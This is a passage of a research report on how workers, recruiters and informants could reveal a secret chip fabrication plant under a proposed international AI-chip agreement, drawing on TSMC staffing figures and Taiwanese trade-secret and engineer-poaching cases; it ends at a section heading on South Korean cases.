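# Workers and human sources as the weak point of secret chip fabrication

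## Why would an agreement on AI chips have to worry about a secret factory?

An undeclared fab (short for "fabrication plant") is a chip factory that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement. No agreement limiting AI chips exists yet, but researchers have drafted several. An agreement that limits AI by tracking chips would only work if the parties knew about every place that makes them, so a single hidden fab could undo it. Such a fab would need a great many skilled people, and the usual answer to the worry is that so many people cannot keep a secret, because one of them would talk, defect or leave a trail for a foreign intelligence service to follow. That answer usually gets only a sentence or two in the literature on AI agreements.

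Governments are a long way from any of this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made by AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement covers chips. Research on checking compliance has gone further than the politics. The latest example is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an international team on what the two powers could verify together.

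### What an AI chip is and how a fab makes one

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training and running an AI system involves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI chips from phone chips by their specialised circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor.

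A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and project a circuit pattern onto the coating, a step called lithography. A developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the coating is gone. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result, before the cycle repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps, and a mistake in one can ruin all the earlier work. The yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, therefore usually starts low in a new fab and rises as engineers tune the process. The finished wafer is tested and cut into separate chips. Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. These last stages often happen in other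 plants.

The industry names each generation of manufacturing process by a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a newer and denser process, though it no longer matches any real dimension on the chip. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of the five-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and that probably only two or three plants ran it. Printing the finest layers on such chips takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. But Scher and colleagues also note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own that already makes some notable AI chips.

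### Why the drafts control chips

AI development runs on computing power, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms fit on a drive and cost almost nothing to copy. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge it the easiest of the three to place under controls that another state can check for that reason.

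The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Under Article VI, monitoring would begin at fabrication and follow each chip until its installation in a declared site, and a fab that the parties cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. Even between parties, a sale of machines for making AI chips would need the consensus of a council whose initial members would be the United States and China.

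The limit of sixteen chips is based on how long chips take to perform a given amount of computation. Total computation is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they sustain, and how long they run. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same share of peak speed, 1,600 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

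The H100 belongs to the five-nanometre generation, and its processor covers 814 square millimetres, so roughly sixty fit on a wafer. Making 1,600 H100s would take fewer than thirty wafers if every processor worked, and fewer than three hundred if only one in ten did. Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement measures, includes two that prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching that in a year would take some 32,000 H100s, or about 530 wafers at perfect yield. A large commercial fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month, so a cheating state might get by with a fab whose output is tiny by commercial standards. It would still have to master the whole process, and it would need a source of memory and packaging.

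### Three ways to cheat

A state that wants AI chips outside the system can divert finished chips instead of building a secret fab. It can let a declared fab make the chips, then take them on the way to a declared data centre or remove them later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests catching this with spot checks, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Diversion needs few accomplices and no engineering. It may also be able to start sooner, because millions of chips already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest and would leave something like a million unaccounted for.

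A declared fab can also hide production, by under-reporting how many wafers it processes or by running machines it has not declared, but inspectors at least know where it is. Baker's remedies include putting counters on the machines, comparing the fab's purchases with its reported output, checking the building against its floor plan, and permanently monitoring everything that leaves the site. The United States and the Soviet Union used this last method at missile assembly plants on each other's territory, with teams of thirty monitors living nearby.

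An undeclared fab escapes every check that begins from a list of known sites. Its chips would have no registered serial numbers and none of the built-in controls that an agreement might require. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, whereas the capacity to make chips can supply new ones for many years, so a diverted stockpile would age while a hidden fab could keep replacing old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that once all new chips enter monitoring, the search for hidden computing power has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. If there were a hidden fab, the search would have to continue for as long as the agreement lasted. Baker lists three safeguards against a hidden fab: watching for signs of construction, tracking what the suppliers of fabs sell and to whom, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors may visit almost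 any place in a country to settle a suspicion.

### What satellites can show and what people can

States watch each other without permission in two broad ways. National technical means are satellites, radar, signals interception and other instruments that work from a distance. Human sources are people who pass on what they know to an intelligence service, an inspector or a journalist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts whistleblowers as national technical means because a state can use them without the other side's consent. Baker treats the two separately, which seems better for this question because satellites and informants fail for quite different reasons.

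Satellites can show a large building going up, and infrared images and power lines hint at what goes on inside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it already feasible to spot the construction of fabs and data centres this way, but they warn that a data centre can be hard to tell from other industrial buildings. The same is true of fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten list them with smelters and paper mills among the ordinary customers that draw heavy power around the clock. From above, a fab that makes permitted older-generation chips for cars may look much like one that makes forbidden chips, and photographs don't show which process the machines inside are running.

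Human sources, such as engineers who work at a secret fab, can reveal its purpose, process generation and output, as well as intentions before there is anything to photograph. But under compartmentation, each employee learns only what the task requires, so an honest witness may know a single step and nothing about the product. Sources may also invent things. Baker notes that in nuclear cases, an accused state can dismiss an outside report as disinformation, and that documents from an intelligence agency might be fakes. An absence of reports is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that a country has no hidden fab or that its engineers are too frightened to speak. A tip is therefore mostly useful as a reason to inspect a particular place.

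Tips have worked well for finding secret nuclear facilities. Baker examined the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because national intelligence agencies had tipped it off. In Iraq, it was acting under special powers after the Gulf War. Its routine procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four. These cases are limited evidence about human sources, because an intelligence agency's tip may rest on a satellite image, an intercepted message or a spy, and Baker does not separate these. In Syria, the tip about the secret reactor arrived after Israel had bombed it. Any such list also leaves out programmes that nobody found.

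### The claim that a secret fab would come to light

In a brief note in a table of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international regulation with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They also argue that a state could hide data centres fairly easily, since one with 5,000 H100s draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They recommend tracking chips from the fab onward instead of counting on finding secret buildings, but this approach fails if a state can hide the fab too.

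Scher and Thiergart's argument is mainly about machines. Fewer than twenty facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV lithography machines could probably prevent covert production for years. They worry that highly capable AI might open up other ways of making chips. They describe their feasibility ratings as quick estimates, mostly held with low confidence, and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

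Koopmanschap and Barten took a firmer view in July 2026, arguing that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because a covert fab capable of making them would be too large and complex to build. They expect this barrier to last for some years but to weaken. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of AI capability (Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year), so an agreement has to keep lowering its threshold, and a smaller, simpler fab becomes enough to break it. Even then, they argue, hidden data centres would defeat the inspectors first, because they are smaller and harder to find than any fab.

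The complexity argument is more convincing than the size argument. The wafer arithmetic suggests that output was never the main obstacle, since cutting production from 530 wafers to 50 leaves the same hundreds of steps for people to run. A falling threshold probably helps a cheater more by making slower, older-generation chips good enough, because more countries have the machines and engineers to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That is a large omission for a secret fab, because the state responsible for enforcement would be the one breaking the rules. China also has its own chip industry, so it would not have to start from nothing.

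Baker is the most cautious of the three. Baker treats undeclared fabs as a theoretical route that verifiers should watch, then mentions human sources in one sentence, as a way to strengthen the other methods through interviews and tips. Baker counts human sources as a layer of defence, but not among the layers that seem able to catch a violation at least nine times in ten.

Little of this is about the people who would work in the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals. Five include protection for whistleblowers, four include human intelligence and interviews, and two include monitoring of researchers' employment. All of these measures are listed under the search for hidden computing power, and none under the control of new chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures for chip manufacturing, from surveillance of new construction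 to verified shutdowns, but none is aimed at employees. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers people in more detail, including anonymous reporting channels and sting operations, but its targets are secret AI projects.

Another entry in Scher and Thiergart's table comes closest to addressing the workforce. They write that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and that a state would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production without them. This suggests the experts are few enough for a foreign intelligence service to track by name, whereas the hope for whistleblowers depends on a workforce so large that someone in it talks. A fab could well have both weaknesses, since it employs rare specialists alongside a much larger staff of technicians, but evidence that the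 specialists are scarce doesn't show that an insider would talk. Neither Scher and Thiergart nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many people a hidden fab would need, or how often insiders in earlier secret programmes talked.

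## How many people does an advanced chip factory need, and how are they trained?

A commercial fab that makes the generation of chips used for AI has about 2,000 to 3,000 staff, and several thousand builders work on the site before it opens. A hidden fab could be much smaller, but it would still need people for every type of machine, so a few hundred is probably about the minimum.

The most useful figures come from TSMC, which has recently opened fabs in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan. Company-wide headcounts for Samsung and Intel are harder to use because they include staff outside contract chipmaking, such as those working on memory chips or chip design. SMIC, the leading Chinese contract manufacturer, makes mostly older-generation chips, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people work on its most advanced line.

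### Builders and installers

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) divides TSMC's construction work into three phases. Crews first put up the foundations, steel frame and outer walls. Electricians and pipefitters then install the power, the piping and the cleanroom, a sealed space with filtered air where the wafers travel. In the last phase, tool hookup, fitters connect each manufacturing machine to its pipes and cables. The first crews would see little more than a large industrial building. Cleanroom fitters would probably recognise a chip factory from the pipes for very pure gases. Hookup crews could read the makers' names and model numbers off the machines, which would narrow down the process generation.

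Field service engineers from the equipment makers install and calibrate the machines and return to repair them. They know what each model can do and can often tell how hard a fab is running it. Those from foreign companies go home afterwards, so a state hiding a fab would have good reason to train its own people for this job.

More than 6,000 people a day worked on the first Kumamoto fab during its 20-month construction, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. The fab had about 1,700 staff soon after it opened, so on an average day the builders outnumbered the later workforce by more than three to one. The total number who worked on the site must have been higher, since different trades work at different stages. In Arizona, the full site should create over 40,000 construction jobs and have over 18,000 people working there, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona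 fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). The 40,000 is a total over many years, so it can't be compared with Kumamoto's daily count.

A state could avoid needing many of these workers by fitting out an existing building, perhaps a spare hall beside a declared fab. It would still need the cleanroom trades, which are scarce even in the United States. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links delays at major projects in Arizona and Ohio to a shortage of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience.

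### Staff and suppliers

Process engineers develop and tune one or a few manufacturing steps, such as etching or deposition. An etching engineer knows the size of the features on the wafer and could identify the process generation from it, but may not know which chip the wafer is for. Process integration engineers make the hundreds of steps work together. There are fewer of them, and they would be the most valuable human sources because they understand the whole process and its yield. Equipment technicians maintain the machines, and operators keep wafers moving through them. Facilities staff run the water, power, air and gas systems, so they know how much the fab consumes, which is a rough measure of how much it makes.

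At the end of 2025, TSMC had 90,557 permanent employees. About half were professionals (mostly engineers), 28% were technicians, and the rest were managers, assistant engineers and clerks. In the United States, scientists and engineers make up 39% of the fabrication workforce, according to Karsten and Koslosky. TSMC's share is probably higher in part because its total includes its research staff.

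Many outsiders also know something about a fab. TSMC's annual report lists twenty-five major suppliers of materials, five each for raw wafers, chemicals, lithography materials, gases and polishing supplies. Their drivers and sales staff would know the delivery address and the quantity ordered. Some suppliers are much more directly involved in production. The gas company Linde runs the gas plant for TSMC's Arizona fab, and Patel and colleagues describe how an outage there sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. In Taiwan, TSMC runs these systems itself, so a fab can operate without an outside company running its gas plant.

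Mask makers pose a more serious risk of leaks. A mask is the plate that carries the circuit pattern for one layer, and a full set contains the layout of the entire chip, so the people who make it could learn more about the product than most of the fab's own staff. TSMC offers in-house mask-making, and a hidden fab could have its masks made at a declared site belonging to the same state. It could also order its chemicals and wafers through that site, so that outside suppliers would never learn the hidden fab's address.

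An average of 57,737 contractors entered TSMC's facilities each day in 2025, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. That is nearly two for every three employees, though the count includes people building new fabs in Taiwan. TSMC also had more than a thousand employees involved in information security that year and used over 1,800 outside guards and other physical security staff, just to protect ordinary commercial secrets.

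### Workers for each thousand wafers

Dividing staff by monthly capacity makes fabs of different sizes comparable. TSMC could make the equivalent of over 17 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2025, or about 1.42 million a month. It had 90,557 employees, or about 64 for every thousand wafers of monthly capacity.

The Kumamoto figure is lower, at about 1,700 staff in April 2025, according to DIGITIMES. The encyclopedia article *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing* lists a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month. Before the first fab opened, Toyota, a part-owner, expected two fabs there to make over 100,000 wafers a month and create more than 3,400 jobs.

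TSMC's Arizona site is closer to what an AI chip needs. Its first fab runs a four-nanometre process, a refinement of the five-nanometre generation used for the H100. The fab can make 30,000 wafers a month, according to NetNewsLedger's *TSMC Arizona Positions Phoenix as Semiconductor Hub*. The site had 3,000 employees in May 2025, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs from the first three fabs, which would be 67 people per thousand wafers of monthly capacity if the other two match the first.

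| Site | Process generation | Staff | Wafers a month | Staff per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first fab, April 2025 | 12 to 28 nm | 1,700 | 55,000 | 31 |
| Kumamoto, two fabs, original plan | 6 to 40 nm | 3,400 | 100,000 | 34 |
| All of TSMC, 2025 | All | 90,557 | 1.42 million | 64 |
| Arizona, three fabs, plan | 4 nm and newer | 6,000 | 90,000 (assumed) | 67 |
| Arizona, first fab, May 2025 | 4 nm | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100 |

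Newer processes seem to take more people per wafer, which makes sense because they have more steps. The comparison is rough because Arizona's 3,000 included trainers and probably people hired early for the second fab, while TSMC's overall total covers research, packaging and sales. All these figures are also based on capacity, the most wafers a fab could process, so a fab running at half capacity would have twice as many workers per wafer started as its figure suggests.

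None of these ratios carries over to a small hidden fab. A fab that started 1,000 wafers a month, with sixty H100-sized processors to a wafer, would make about 72,000 usable processors a year even if only one in ten worked. At TSMC's overall ratio it would have 64 employees, which is too few. TSMC's job advertisement for technicians in Kumamoto describes 12-hour day and night shifts, with three days on and three days off. Each post therefore needs four people, two for each day's shifts and two to replace them on their days off, before allowing for holidays or illness. Sixty-four people would fill only sixteen posts, with nobody left to do the engineering.

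Fifty posts seems a more reasonable guess for a line with every type of machine, which means 200 technicians and operators. If engineers and scientists made up 39% of the total, as in the United States, the fab would have about 330 staff, roughly five times as many per wafer as TSMC. Working only the day shift would reduce the total to about 230 by cutting a hundred technicians, but it would slow production. The number of posts is the least certain part of this estimate, which excludes guards, mask makers and suppliers.

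### Training engineers and technicians

For the CSET brief, Karsten and Koslosky searched a database of job adverts for production roles at companies that run fabs in the United States. They used a language model to remove the passages in which employers describe themselves, then filtered the adverts with keywords for each manufacturing step. This left 3,441 postings from 31 employers between January 2023 and April 2025. Engineers were the largest group, followed by technicians and software developers. Few postings from TSMC or Samsung met the criteria, even though both were building large American fabs, so the sample is thin where it would be most useful here. Job adverts also measure vacancies, so they can't show how many people a fab employs. The 39% share comes from earlier research that the brief cites.

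In a 2023 survey by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, companies said that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of specialised training on top of their degree. Technicians can start much sooner. More than 900 people have completed a ten-day, forty-hour course at Arizona community colleges that covers cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools. Intel is trying out a one-year apprenticeship for facilities technicians. Industry participants at a CSET roundtable were more worried about finding people with advanced degrees than about finding technicians.

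A state building a hidden fab could train technicians within months, but fabs usually recruit them locally, so a remote site would have to bring them in and house them. Engineers take years to train and come from fewer places. TSMC hires most of its Arizona engineers from one university, Arizona State, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025).

### Why experienced people are hard to replace

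A company can license, reverse-engineer or steal designs and documents. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, list know-how as a separate input because much of it is tacit knowledge gained over years of work. For example, an engineer learns which small drifts in a measurement will ruin a batch. TSMC bases its staff development on the rule that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and 10% from courses. This is a management rule of thumb, but the way TSMC opens fabs abroad is consistent with it.

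TSMC sent recruits for its Arizona and Kumamoto fabs to Taiwan to learn in working fabs. The research firm TrendForce reported that TSMC had hired around 800 local people for Kumamoto by the time the first machines arrived, and that most of them had gained experience in Taiwan. TSMC also sent experienced staff to the new fabs. Just under half of Arizona's 3,000 employees in May 2025 were Taiwanese, mostly on temporary assignments to train newcomers. The share had been much the same when the site had 2,200 people, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 9to5Mac. At Kumamoto, TSMC and its partner Sony supplied about 600 of the 1,700 staff, by TrendForce's figures. So between a third and a half of the workforce at these new fabs came from existing ones.

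Even TSMC postponed full production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 after failing to find enough skilled staff to install advanced equipment (Fortune, 2024). More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went there on three-year assignments. As those assignments neared their end, TrendForce noted that the local pool of replacements was limited.

Once the people were in place, the transfer worked very well, and Arizona's early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that the process had already run in Taiwan for over two years and that the first products were mostly small chips, which tend to have higher yields than large AI processors. The result is still worrying for hidden fabs, because a state with a working declared fab could copy a mature process by moving a few hundred experienced people. A state without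 one would also have to develop the process.

In a large company, people might not notice that those employees had gone. TSMC recorded 33,483 internal transfers in 2025, more than one for every three employees, and planned to hire another 8,000 people in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). A few hundred moves would hardly stand out in those totals. Colleagues might notice if the best integration engineers all left at once, but they would need some reason to find that suspicious.

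China has much of what this would take. Grunewald and Phenicie note that SMIC reached volume production of seven-nanometre chips in 2023, about five years after TSMC. Some Chinese engineers have therefore already brought an advanced process into production. TSMC also trains people in China. It had 6,907 employees in Asia outside Taiwan at the end of 2025, and most of them probably worked at its fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai, though not on its newest processes. Chinese companies have also recruited from Taiwan and South Korea. New graduates could fill many of the remaining jobs. If American training times apply, an engineer hired when construction began would be ready about when the fab opened, provided experienced people were free to teach.

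### How many people would know, and when

Hundreds of people know about a fab long before it makes a chip. TSMC had hired its first 250 employees for Arizona by April 2021 (Greater Phoenix Economic Council, *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*, 2021), more than three years before volume production. The Kumamoto fab had over a thousand staff when its first machines arrived, about a year before production. The second Arizona fab was due to receive machines in late 2026, with production planned for the second half of 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

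The number of people who know about the fab also keeps growing after it opens, because workers leave and are replaced. Even at TSMC's 2025 turnover rate of 2.9%, a fab with 2,000 employees would add 58 former employees a year. A state could forbid its engineers to resign, but some would still leave because of illness or retirement.

The estimates for a small hidden line in the table below assume 1,000 wafers a month in an existing building. The staff figure of 330 comes from the shift calculation, and the figures for the earlier stages are guesses. Each row counts the people involved at that stage, so it leaves out those who worked only on earlier stages. Most of these people might never learn that the fab is undeclared, even if they know it exists.

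| Stage | Commercial fab | Small hidden line | What they could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and first hiring | About 250 recruits (Arizona, 2021), plus planners | 50 to 100 | Location, purpose and intended process generation |
| Construction | Over 6,000 a day (Kumamoto) | 200 to 1,000 | A cleanroom and its size, but rarely the product |
| Machine installation | Over 1,000 staff (Kumamoto, 2023), plus fitters and field service engineers | 200 to 500 | Machine models, and so the likely process generation |
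| First production | 1,700 (Kumamoto) to 3,000 (Arizona) | About 330, plus mask makers and suppliers | One step each, or the whole process for integration engineers |
| Steady operation | About 2,000 per fab (Arizona plan), plus contractors and some 60 new leavers a year | About 330, plus some 10 new leavers a year | The same, and output over time |

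## What has the hiring of Taiwanese, Korean and other foreign engineers revealed?

A state that lacks experienced process engineers has to find them abroad. Chinese chipmakers have hired abroad for more than twenty years, mostly from TSMC and Samsung, and the companies that lost staff and their governments have responded with lawsuits and prosecutions. These cases are the best public evidence of how easily outsiders can detect the staffing of a fab. Large-scale foreign recruitment seems to come to light, though often years late. The cases are much weaker evidence about a fab staffed by people who already work in China.

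From the start, SMIC hired people from TSMC. Its founder, Richard Chang, had run a Taiwanese chipmaker that TSMC bought in 2000. In 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in California, alleging that it had hired more than a hundred TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005. TSMC later sued again, and after a jury found against SMIC, it agreed in 2009 to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares.

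The Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly estimated that more than 3,000 Taiwanese chip engineers had moved to China by 2019. That was nearly a tenth of the island's semiconductor research and development engineers. The figure probably includes many chip designers, who would be little use in running a fab.

### Liang Mong-song's path from TSMC to SMIC

Liang Mong-song was the engineer whose moves mattered most. He spent 17 years at TSMC and became a leader of its process research. He left in 2009, reportedly after losing out on a promotion, and taught at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, which has close ties to Samsung. He joined Samsung in 2011.

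TSMC sued Liang that year. Its evidence included an expert comparison of the two companies' chips, which found that Samsung's process had grown more like TSMC's with each generation from 45 to 28 nanometres. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was selling chips made with a 14-nanometre process, which had reached volume production slightly before TSMC's equivalent process did, so the ruling came too late to stop any transfer of know-how. The comparison was possible only because both companies sold their chips openly, which a hidden fab would not do.

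Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017, when the company was still struggling with its 28-nanometre process. Two years later SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips in volume. In December 2020 the board appointed Chiang Shang-yi, another TSMC veteran, vice-chairman. Liang offered to resign, and his letter to the board leaked to the Chinese press. He wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of technology in about three years, that development of the seven-nanometre process was complete, and that trial production could begin the following April.

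SMIC had made no such announcement. Outsiders got physical proof only in July 2022, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, identified a seven-nanometre SMIC chip from a bitcoin-mining machine. Liang's letter, prompted by a quarrel over an appointment, had revealed the state of China's most advanced process nineteen months earlier. He had every reason to boast in it, but the chip confirmed his main claim. He stayed at SMIC, which disclosed that it had given him an apartment worth 22.5 million yuan, or about $3.4 million.

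One person can easily get too much credit for this. Chiang had earlier run HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan that also planned to make advanced chips. According to Nikkei, HSMC and a similar company in Jinan had each hired more than fifty former TSMC employees by 2020. Both projects collapsed without bringing an advanced process into production. Liang had the advantage of joining a company with thousands of staff and many years of manufacturing experience. Someone looking for a hidden fab would probably learn more from tracking whole teams than from tracking one prominent engineer.

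### How recruiters disguise the employer

Taiwan forbids mainland Chinese companies to do business or recruit on the island without official approval. Many recruit there anyway by hiding that they are Chinese. In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, which handles counter-espionage, announced that it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. Its agents had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. The bureau accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese office that looked like an ordinary foreign investment and hired local engineers. The accusation was that SMIC had hidden its nationality from Taiwan, not that it had hidden a fab.

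A front company can grow large before anyone acts. In 2021 Taiwanese prosecutors accused Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining chips, of hiring more than a hundred engineers through two local firms over about three years. The penalties are often light. In April 2025 the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) fined a company NT$500,000, about $16,000, for doing unauthorised business for a mainland enterprise, and gave its head a suspended six-month sentence. In August the court imposed the same fine on another company and gave two people terms of five and six months. The defendants in both cases confessed. The offence covers any unapproved business, whether or not it involves recruitment.

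Other recruiters approach engineers one at a time through headhunters. Pay is the main attraction. The start-ups in Wuhan and Jinan offered up to two and a half times what TSMC paid, according to Nikkei. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the standard type of computer memory), paid one former Samsung researcher about 2.9 billion won, or roughly $2 million, over six years. Such offers are hard to keep secret because most people who receive one will turn it down and can tell their colleagues about it.

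CXMT's recruits took precautions that look like those of an intelligence operation. According to prosecutors, they joined through a front company and agreed that anyone who was arrested or stopped from leaving South Korea would warn the others by sending four heart symbols. The signal became public because investigators discovered it.

### Taiwan's criminal cases

In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to increase the penalties for stealing "national core key technologies", which now include chip processes of 14 nanometres and below. The most prominent case under the act so far involved Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local subsidiary of a Japanese equipment maker, and had no connection to China. Chen Li-ming had worked on yield at TSMC before joining the subsidiary's marketing division. From August 2023 Chen persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops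 and photographed the screens with a phone, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the relevant database, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who didn't know why he wanted it.

The files included information on etching equipment for TSMC's two-nanometre process. Prosecutors said Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders for TSMC's newest fabs (Taipei Times, 2026). TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors charged three people that August. In January 2026 they brought further charges over 14-nanometre secrets against Chen Li-ming, two other people and Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary, according to Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026).

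In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, and two other TSMC engineers to three and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million by Newsday's conversion), but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same sum in compensation to TSMC and the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

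After the first indictments, Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the two-nanometre secrets had reached third parties. But the photography went on for almost two years inside a company with more than a thousand people working on information security.

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act, in the first prosecution over an alleged attempt to take such technology to China. They want a seven-year sentence. They allege that between May 2023 and February 2024 the deputy manager planned a company in China with Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese national with a Hong Kong passport. The company would recruit Taiwanese engineers under what the two called the Blue Sea Project, according to Liu, in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*. The deputy manager allegedly copied 21 confidential documents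 on processes and materials and studied them at home to impress Chinese investors and technical experts.

Reports differ on how many people prosecutors charged. Charlene Chen (2026) reports four in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. But the prosecutors' statement, which Hsieh (謝, 2026) relays at length in *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*, mentions only the deputy manager's indictment. Prosecutors dropped the case against Ding, who had died. The figure of four may come from the May searches of five places, when investigators interviewed three people and checked a fourth. On 22 July the court ordered the deputy manager held for three more months, according to CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026).

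TSMC spotted the copying and recovered all the documents before anyone could use them in China. Investigators were separately led to the deputy manager by evidence from their inquiry into Ding, a suspected spy. Hsieh reports that Ding allegedly took orders from an office of the Chinese military's political department in Nanning and met the deputy manager through an earlier recruit. Without the spy inquiry, the case might have looked like one employee copying files, and the plan to hire engineers might not have been discovered.

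Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, caught an engineer much faster. Prosecutors indicted the former senior engineer on 10 August 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). The engineer had been talking to Chinese headhunters on WeChat since 2025 and resigned in February 2026. On three nights over holiday weekends in March and April, the engineer allegedly hid a small camera among snacks to get it past the metal detectors, then filmed 32 items of process information from a screen. These details come from *想高薪跳槽中國！南亞科工程師把零食當成道具 離譜竊密手法曝* by SETN (三立新聞網). Nanya's security team identified the engineer from door records and from the camera's wireless signal, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks*. The charges are trade-secret theft and breach of trust. Prosecutors found no evidence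 that the material had left Taiwan.

An older DRAM case shows how hard it can be to prove that a Chinese company was behind a theft. In 2015 and 2016, employees in Taiwan of the American company Micron moved to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and took Micron's secrets with them. UMC was developing a memory process for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-backed company. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 and paid $60 million, but in 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua for lack of proof.

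### South Korea's cases over memory technology

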